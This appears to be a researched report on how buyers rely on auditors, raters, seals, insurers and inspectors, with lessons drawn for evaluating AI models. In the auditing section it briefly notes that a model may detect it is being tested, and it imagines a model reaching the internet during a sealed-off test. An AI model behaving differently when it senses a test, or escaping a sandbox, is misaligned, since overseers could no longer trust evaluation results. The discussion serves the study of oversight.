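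One exception to these poor results suggests that weaker safeguards can help when buyers have several of them together. Adding competition to verifiability raised the gains realised from 16% to 34%. Adding reputation as well raised them to 46% and reduced undertreatment to 36%. Those gains are still only about half of what liability achieved by itself. Each of these versions had only six groups of players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

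### Why seeing the repair did not help

Verifiability should keep a seller honest when she earns the same from both repairs. But only about 4% of offers under verifiability had such prices, while about 95% made the minor repair more profitable. The most common offer was 6 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and her buyer would each earn 3 on average. But the seller earns 4 from the minor repair and only 2 from the major one, and many sellers did the minor repair when the buyer needed the major one.

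Bad pricing only partly explains the cheating, because sellers who posted equal-profit prices often cheated too. They did the major repair in 40% of the cases where the buyer needed only the minor one. At prices of 4 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one, for example, the seller earns 2 either way. If the car has a minor fault, the buyer gains 6 from the minor repair but only 2 from the major one, so the seller can reduce his gain to match hers without losing any profit.

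Dulleck and colleagues conclude that sellers differ in how they feel about what buyers earn, with some generous and others envious. With no rules, the theory predicts the worst possible outcome, so generous sellers can only improve on it. Under verifiability it predicts the best possible outcome, which envious sellers can only make worse. Liability is robust to both kinds of seller because it rules out undertreatment, and a seller who overcharges anyway would gain nothing from unnecessary work, which would cost her money without hurting the buyer.

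In an earlier version of the paper, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) worked out what sellers would do if they cared about treating buyers properly, in the spirit of the Hippocratic oath, as well as about money. This model seemed to fit the students' behavior better than the purely selfish one where the two made different predictions. A companion experiment with fixed prices also gives some support to the explanation about envy and generosity, because only a minority of sellers in it acted as if they cared only about money.

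Envy of customers is probably a minor problem at an AI company, but the problem with prices is more likely to carry over. Developers who publish which safety tests they ran give customers something like verifiability. A hospital can see that a developer ran a certain test, but can't tell whether the model needed a different one. This keeps the developer honest only if thorough testing is as profitable as light testing. It probably isn't, because thorough tests cost money and delay the release, and customers who can't tell which kind they are getting have little reason to pay more for thorough testing.

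Liability's success in the laboratory is also hard to transfer to real markets. The experimenters imposed liability by removing the students' option to undertreat, whereas a law can only threaten to punish sellers afterwards. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability requires someone to verify the outcome, which is often difficult even in medicine, since a court can't see whether a patient is still in pain. The outcome may also depend on what the buyer did. A court could hold an AI developer liable for a model that leaked patient records, but the threat of liability is weaker for catastrophic risk. A developer may release an unsafe model and be lucky for years, and if a catastrophe does happen, the damage may be far greater than the company could pay for.

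Another advantage the laboratory buyers had over buyers of AI was that they found out after every round whether the repair had worked. Some economists use "credence good" for things whose quality the buyer never observes, such as tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. Protection against a rare AI catastrophe is closer to this kind of good. Whether buyers can detect cheating may also affect how well reputation works. In earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, buyers always detected cheating, and reputation made a large difference. Dulleck and colleagues think reputation made less difference in their own game because some cheating could go undetected. If they are right, a developer's reputation should be an even weaker safeguard against failures that may not appear for decades.

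### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Buyers who can't check a seller can ask a verifier to do it, but then they have to rely on the verifier. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that might pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. Companies do the same with accountants, and bond issuers do the same with rating agencies.

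The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to meet technical standards, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing an inaccurate report.

Before starting the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues talked to the regulator, the auditors and the plants, who all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

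The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
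- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

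Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% were just below it, between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one that passes without attracting attention. Some auditors reported clean plants as dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a standard figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

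Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. For particles, auditors under the new rules still put 39% of readings in the narrow band below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

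### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Almost all the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and most of them remained over the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. If the regulator had ignored accurate reports, the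 plants would have had little reason to clean up.

A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which account for part of the average fall. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes caused the result, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no rechecks can keep the money without doing the work. Rechecks are weaker if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take samples will not take them.

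Pay for accuracy started only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. At the start of that year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, compared with the other plants. Pay for accuracy is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed then.

The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Gujarat later adopted the central idea. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and cited the findings in a revised version dated January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors.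 But adoption doesn't provide further evidence that the reform works. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people rechecking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

### From factory chimneys to AI models

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI evaluation. An AI evaluator who depends on developers for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, even if her methods are much better. The experiment also gives a reason to look beyond her character and qualifications, because Gujarat's auditors had the required qualifications and the same audit firms reported differently when people other than their clients chose them, paid them and checked their work.

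It is less clear that the remedy would work for AI auditing. Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing a standard job that took about a day per visit. An evaluator may need much longer to understand an AI developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business. Reformers of AI auditing would need both interchangeable auditors and someone with the power to act on a bad report.

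The recheck is the hardest part to copy. The colleges could take another sample at the same place with the same equipment and compare their result with the auditor's. Nobody can do that for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that a certain failure happens less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. If the failure requires an unusual situation that she hasn't thought of, she may learn very little even from three million trials.

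Paying for accuracy has the same problem. In Gujarat, an auditor who recorded a false reading risked losing money within the year. An AI evaluator who wrongly rates a catastrophic risk as low may never be found out, and one who rightly rates it as high may seem alarmist if nothing happens.

Rechecks are also better at catching lies than at catching bad methods. The colleges in Gujarat could use the same procedures as the auditors because people already knew how to measure particles in smoke. But if two AI evaluators run the same flawed test, the second will confirm the first's mistake.

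Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. The colleges avoided this by turning up without warning. Someone evaluating an AI model can also keep the test date secret, but the model may detect from the content that it is being tested.

Many AI safety claims are more like pollution readings, though. A second team can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether the scores are right, and whether a filter blocks the requests it should. It can also read a random sample of the test records. For instance, if a model had reached the internet during a test meant to be sealed off, outsiders sampling the records might notice before the developer did, without having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

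## What customers rely on: ratings, seals, certificates and insurance

Bond investors have relied on raters for more than a century, so researchers can compare many of the raters' judgements with what happened later. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. The three big agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use letter grades that run from AAA down to C or D. Bonds rated BBB or better count as "investment grade", and many investors are allowed to hold only these bonds.

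John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. His grades had no legal force, and public information largely explained them. But *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return for holding it.

### Who pays for the rating

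At first, agencies charged the investors who used their ratings, but this became harder once subscribers could copy the ratings cheaply. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the observation that agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s, just as low-cost photocopying spread. These borrowers, called issuers, want a high rating because it lowers the interest they pay.

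Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a category, and the difference from Moody's disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

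The effect is modest, but it fits the pattern a conflict of interest would produce. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply adopted Moody's methods, we would expect ratings to have risen across a wider range of bonds.

Long relationships between agencies and issuers may have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors paid less for those firms' bonds, so some investors seem to have noticed that the ratings were too high.

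Going back to charging investors for credit ratings might not solve the problem. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. Regulators make some investors set aside more capital against low-rated bonds, so those investors also benefit from generous ratings. Similarly, a hospital's purchasing department that needs a certificate mainly to complete a file may prefer a lenient certifier to a strict one.

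### What happened when a third agency grew

Many US policymakers expected more competition between credit rating agencies to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, while its share in air, water, truck and pipeline transport rose only from 12% to 15%.

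Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the prices investors paid. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less well. In one version of the analysis, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms when Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

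Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. An agency that rates carefully gives up some business now to protect its future profits, and it has less reason to do so if a rival will take part of those profits. Careless rating is more tempting because mistakes emerge slowly. Many bonds receive their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature.

But Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so the industries where it grew may have differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn checked whether defaults were harder to predict in those industries, and found that company accounts predicted them as well as elsewhere. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question and dealt with this problem differently, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. Becker and Milbourn also caution against applying their result to other markets.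 They cite research in which competition had good effects on stock analysts, whose forecasts can be checked sooner and who are not paid by the companies they analyse.

AI evaluation is more like bond rating than stock analysis in that feedback comes slowly. A new evaluator would add capacity but would not necessarily make existing evaluators stricter.

### Why issuers shop and agencies inflate

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents a mathematical model of the credit ratings market. In the model, an issuer asks an agency for a rating, sees the proposed rating, and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are sophisticated and allow for the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take the rating at face value. Trusting investors are not necessarily foolish, and the paper gives the example of a pension fund manager whose pay hardly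 depends on how the fund's investments turn out.

Inflating ratings can be profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all bonds are good and always repay 100. The other half are bad and have a 40% chance of repaying nothing, so they are worth 60 on average. An investor who can't tell good bonds from bad will pay 80 for either, but a trusting investor will pay 100 for a bond with a good rating. The issuer of a bad bond will therefore pay for a good rating but not for a bad one.

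Suppose a rating agency's fee is 5 and it knows that a bond is bad. If it says so, it earns nothing. If it rates the bond as good, it earns 5, but there is a 40% chance that the bond will default and the agency will be found out. Being found out would cost it future business worth 15, so its expected loss is 6 and it does better to be honest. In a boom, when bad bonds default only 20% of the time, the expected loss is 3 and inflating the rating is profitable. Inflating is also profitable at a 40% default rate if there are so many trusting investors that issuers will pay a fee of 10.

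A rating agency would not profit from inflating its ratings if every investor were sophisticated. Investors would know that the agency called every bond good, so a good rating would not raise a bond's price and no issuer would pay for the rating.

Issuers can mislead investors even when rating agencies are honest, by shopping among agencies and publishing only the best rating. Suppose two agencies each mistake a bad bond for a good one 20% of the time, independently of each other. An issuer who shops between them will get a good rating for a bad bond 36% of the time. If each agency made this mistake only 2% of the time, shopping would raise the figure to just 4%. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that issuers gain little by shopping when assets are simple, because agencies agree about them, but that agencies disagree enough about complex assets to make shopping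 worthwhile.

Bolton and colleagues find that investors are often worse served by two rating agencies than by one. They propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, which removes the agency's reward for inflating it. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so they would also have to publish every rating they asked for. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully, so someone would have to oversee its methods. Gujarat's pollution regulator also combined several measures, including fixed fees and rechecks.

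An AI developer can likewise shop for a good result by commissioning several outside tests and publishing only the flattering ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

### Complex securities before the 2008 crisis

The failures were much larger for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The creator of a CDO pools loans or bonds, often backed by mortgages, and sells investors claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top one can be safe even if some of the loans fail. Since AAA tranches sell for higher prices, the creator wants as much of the CDO as possible to be rated AAA.

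*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) analysed 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) rated by one of the top agencies, comparing the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. According to the 2009 draft, the actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and 12.1 percentage points larger on average. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the smallest AAA share, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

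The managers' experience and safeguards such as insurance did not explain the agency's adjustments to its model's results. The agency's analysts may have known other things that the model left out, but the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In the draft, Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had kept to its model and its published default standards.

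*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011) reports that, within a single agency, the department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives, and the CDOs that received the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid extra for two ratings. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other raised its ratings above what its own model supported. The second rating was therefore not independent of the first, and was worth less than investors paid for it.

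*The Credit Rating Crisis* suggests the opposite. In its data, tranches rated by a single agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for the best rating. This paper counted early downgrades and the other study counted defaults, so issuers may have shopped for ratings while agencies also matched each other's leniency. More than 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis were of securities that had been rated AAA.

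The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends letting rating agencies charge issuers, points out that even among CDOs and mortgage-backed securities, lower-rated ones defaulted more often over ten years. So the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. This helps an investor choosing between two bonds, but not a pension fund whose rules treat every AAA bond as safe. Like the pension fund, a voter who reads that an AI model's catastrophic risk is "low" needs to know how large the risk is, not just which of two models is riskier.

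### Seals of trust on websites

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals to reassure visitors about privacy. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether certified sites deserved more trust than uncertified ones. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads to look for spyware.

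| Among about half a million popular sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |

Most certified sites were trustworthy, but visitors were wrong to treat the seal as a good sign. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 17 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it.

Seals can attract less trustworthy sites, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to send hundreds of emails a week gains more. Strict checks would keep such sites out, but the seal issuer TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not find that any required a site to change its practices.

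If visitors learned quickly, they would ignore a worthless seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so the good sites that join first give the seal a reputation that worse sites can later exploit. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of a fuller list of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to assume that sites behaved in 1998 as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

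TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman singled out was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. Edelman also had an interest to declare, since he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A few errors in the list would not overturn Edelman's result, because about 27 of the 50 untrustworthy certified sites would have to be misclassified to remove the difference. TRUSTe's better objection is that its seal covered a site's privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and checked the software the site offered for download. But visitors were unlikely to know that, and Edelman argues that they took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

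A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although with so few sites this could be luck. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

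TRUSTe is also a well-documented case of a certifier failing to make the checks it had promised. In 2014 it agreed to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly recertifications it advertised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had conducted reviews in a majority of cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The settlement cost TRUSTe $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed review, while the company charged sites up to $7,999 a year for its seal.

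### What business customers of AI ask for

Before a company buys an AI product, it often asks the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the vendor's controls in areas such as security, availability and privacy. Much of the evidence for this demand comes from companies that sell help with getting a report. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*, describes an advertising campaign in which one such company warned AI start-ups in New York that they were losing deals because they had no SOC 2 report.

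Customers can also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, or to AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's newer standard for AI agents. Agents carry out tasks, such as answering customers or changing records, with little supervision. Customers can write further protections into the contract.

| What the customer gets | What it covers | What it leaves open |
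|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over its own systems and data | How the AI model behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI | Whether any particular model is safe |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards and tests for an agent, against failures such as data leaks and harmful output | Whether the underlying model is misaligned, and how its developer uses unreleased models |
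| Contract terms | What the vendor promises and what it pays if it breaks the promise | Harm to outsiders, and losses above any cap |

A SOC 2 report does not cover the risks of advanced models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risks, not that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. AIUC-1 provides more direct evidence of safety because it involves testing the product itself, but the tests can miss rare failures.

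These documents can still be useful. A SOC 2 report, for example, is relevant to the hospital's concern about leaks of patient data. But the hospital would be wrong to treat it as a general sign of safety, as visitors treated the TRUSTe seal. And once every vendor has a certificate, customers can no longer use it to tell careful vendors from careless ones.

Business certificates have some of the conflicts of interest found in bond ratings. Vendors generally choose and pay their own auditors. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company that sells clients software to prepare for an audit and, through its own accounting firm, the audit itself. Other accountants review the firm's work, which provides some protection, but the company may still lose a software customer if a client fails its audit.

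In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of fabricating evidence for hundreds of customers. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports in a leaked spreadsheet had identical text. Delve replied that outside auditors issued the reports and that it provided only software and templates. Templates could explain some of the identical text, and the accusations remain unproven.

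Whatever the truth about Delve, a buyer who files an audit report without reading it would not notice a fake. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. Timing matters especially for AI, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

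Contract terms can hold the vendor to something closer to liability, which protected buyers well in the laboratory experiments with students. For example, the vendor could promise to report security incidents within a day and to pay for the harm if patient data leaks. The hospital can benefit from such a promise without assessing the vendor's security, but it must be able to show that a leak happened and that the vendor can afford to pay.

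### What an insurer's decision reveals

An insurer that covers AI risk loses money if it underestimates the risk, whereas a rating agency that makes the same mistake keeps its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect what it insures, as boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century. If an insurer examines the hospital's AI system and offers cheap cover for errors in patient letters, that is some evidence that such errors will be rare or inexpensive.

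Insurance is much weaker evidence about catastrophes than about smaller losses, because insurers limit what they pay. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 million and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year. The catastrophe adds only $1,000 a year to the insurer's expected costs, whether it would do $10 million of damage or $10 billion. The insurer has little reason to find out which, so customers can learn almost nothing about it from the price of the policy.

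Insurers have also been asking to leave AI out of their policies. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests for these exclusions "one way or the other". They also proposed that governments buying from frontier AI companies require explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that cover.

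An insurer may exclude AI from a policy even if it does not think AI is dangerous. It may lack the claims records it needs to set a price, want to sell AI cover separately, or fear many claims at once. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a $10 million policy and a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the claims are unrelated, it can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million. If the customers all use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, it will probably pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion in a single year. The average yearly cost is the same, but a $10 billion bill could bankrupt the insurer.

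If the hospital's policy excludes AI for any reason, the hospital will bear the losses itself unless the vendor has agreed to pay them. It should find out who would pay before it signs the contract.

### What a purchase reveals

Customers buy AI partly because it is useful, so their willingness to buy it doesn't show that they think it is safe. Suppose a hospital expects a $100,000 model to save $500,000 of staff time a year and to make errors that cost $50,000. If it learned that the errors would cost three times as much, it would still buy the model. It might not even consider the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

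Bond prices are better evidence of trust, because investors want a bond only for the money it will pay. When John Moody's low grades pushed prices down in 1909, it was most likely because investors believed him. An AI product has no price that reflects its safety separately from its usefulness.

Companies can measure how a certificate affects customers. Edelman notes that a website can show its seal to a random selection of visitors and compare how many of them register with how many of the others do. An AI vendor could do the same with a certificate on its sales page. If visitors who saw the certificate bought more, the vendor would know that customers valued it, but they might value it just as much if nobody had done the checks.

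## How technical authorities won and lost trust: boilers, aircraft and radioactive fallout

From 1838, owners of American steamboats needed a certificate showing that an inspector had examined the boiler. Many inspectors barely looked, and boilers kept exploding. Later in the century an insurance company, which had a better reason to look closely, began inspecting factory boilers.

People can also lose trust in technical authorities, sometimes quickly. In March 2019, aviation regulators around the world stopped following the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about three days of an air crash. In the summer of 1986, sheep farmers in north-west England began to doubt government scientists after a forecast about radioactive fallout proved badly wrong.

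### Boilers on the western rivers

A steam boiler is a closed iron vessel that bursts if the metal is too weak for the pressure inside. Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries often had several. Passengers could not judge the strength of the iron or see the water level. They relied on the captain, who in the early years was often a part-owner with less experience than his crew. The captain relied on an engineer, who might have trained for only three months.

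The engineers did not know why boilers exploded either. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a popular theory that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The federal government paid for the research, but few people on the rivers heard about it because the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal. The findings spread more widely in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

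Travellers could hardly miss the explosions, but these misled them about the trend in risk. The estimates that Langlois and colleagues use imply 4 explosions and 30 deaths on the western rivers in 1825, and 16 explosions and 256 deaths in 1850. Passengers and crew together travelled about 32 times as far in 1850, so the risk of dying in an explosion, per mile travelled, had fallen by almost three-quarters. A newspaper reader would still have concluded that steamboats were becoming more dangerous.

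Congress reacted to individual disasters more than to the trend. Several states had passed inspection laws, starting with Alabama in 1826, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these had little effect because they covered only travel within each state. In April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year.

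In the 1838 Act, the U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making boilers from inspecting them, but left the boat's owner to pay the inspector, whose only income from the work was that fee. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Congress passed a second Act in 1852.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspector | The boat's owner, $5 per inspection | The federal government |
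| What the inspector had to do | Examine the boiler twice a year, with no set criteria | Test it every year at one and a half times its working pressure |
| Effect on explosions | None that Langlois and colleagues could detect | A large fall |

For the pressure test, the inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split during the inspection instead of exploding with passengers on board. Inspectors under the 1838 Act looked at the outside of the boiler, which revealed very little about its strength.

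To estimate the effect of the 1852 Act, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. They projected about 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but there were only 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with 3.7 projected and 2.2 observed. The long decline would therefore have continued without the Act, but the Act seems to have brought much of the improvement forward by several years.

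These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying inspectors differently. The Act also introduced the pressure test, licences for engineers and compulsory safety valves. Around the same time, boat owners were adopting a new pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The comparison also covers only eight years after the Act.

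Sources disagree even on the death tolls. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. The series that Langlois and colleagues use implies about 390 deaths in the whole of 1851 and 1852. Their series covers only the western rivers, which may explain part of the difference.

The 1852 Act also created an inspection service, which had nine supervising inspectors according to *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992). Engineers on the boats did not accept everything the new authorities required. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes their revolt against the Evans safety guard, a device that the Treasury Department had introduced. Bernhardt treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology, so on his account the engineers were not simply being stubborn.

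### An inspector who pays for failures

The 1838 Act had also tried to protect passengers through the courts by treating an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Liability protected buyers well in the laboratory experiments, but few victims of steamboat explosions sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Congress dropped the provision in 1852.

Inspection did not end the disasters either. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, carrying far more people than its certificate allowed, exploded on the Mississippi. Carrier Management (2023) puts the deaths at more than 1,800, though other estimates are lower. Around this time, boilers on land were also exploding, about one every four days across the country.

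A group of business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, had been discussing the problem, and in 1866 some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company both inspected and insured its customers' boilers. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the founders meant the insurance to encourage owners to have their boilers inspected and to guarantee that the inspections were good.

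The guarantee is worth something because the insurer can expect to lose money if it covers a dangerous boiler. Suppose an insurer charges $100 a year to cover $10,000 of damage, and its inspector finds a crack that gives the boiler a 1 in 20 chance of exploding that year. If he passes the boiler, the insurer can expect to pay out $500 on a policy that brings in $100, so it will do better to insist on a repair or refuse the customer. An inspector under the 1838 Act earned $5 whether or not the boiler later exploded, and if he was strict, the owner might hire someone else next time.

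A factory owner could follow this reasoning without knowing anything about metal. He only needed to know that the insurer would pay for an explosion, could afford to, and saw enough explosions to learn from its mistakes. A boiler exploded every four days on average, so the last condition was easy to meet.

In January 1871, the company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to a report republished in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They considered 163 of the defects dangerous, including 25 of the 47 fractures. But they examined only 363 boilers from the inside and tested 106 under pressure, so even an inspector with money at stake did not do every check on every boiler.

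Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* claims that the "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers. The company has an interest in saying so. To show that its inspections prevented explosions, someone would need to compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones. A lower explosion rate among insured boilers would not be enough, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance and the company could refuse to insure the riskiest boilers.

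Private insurance did not cover every boiler, and states had different rules or none. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then set up a committee to write a common code and published it in 1915. States and cities gradually adopted the code into law, so inspectors working for different employers could check a boiler against the same published rules. If one inspector passed a boiler that broke those rules, another could show the mistake.

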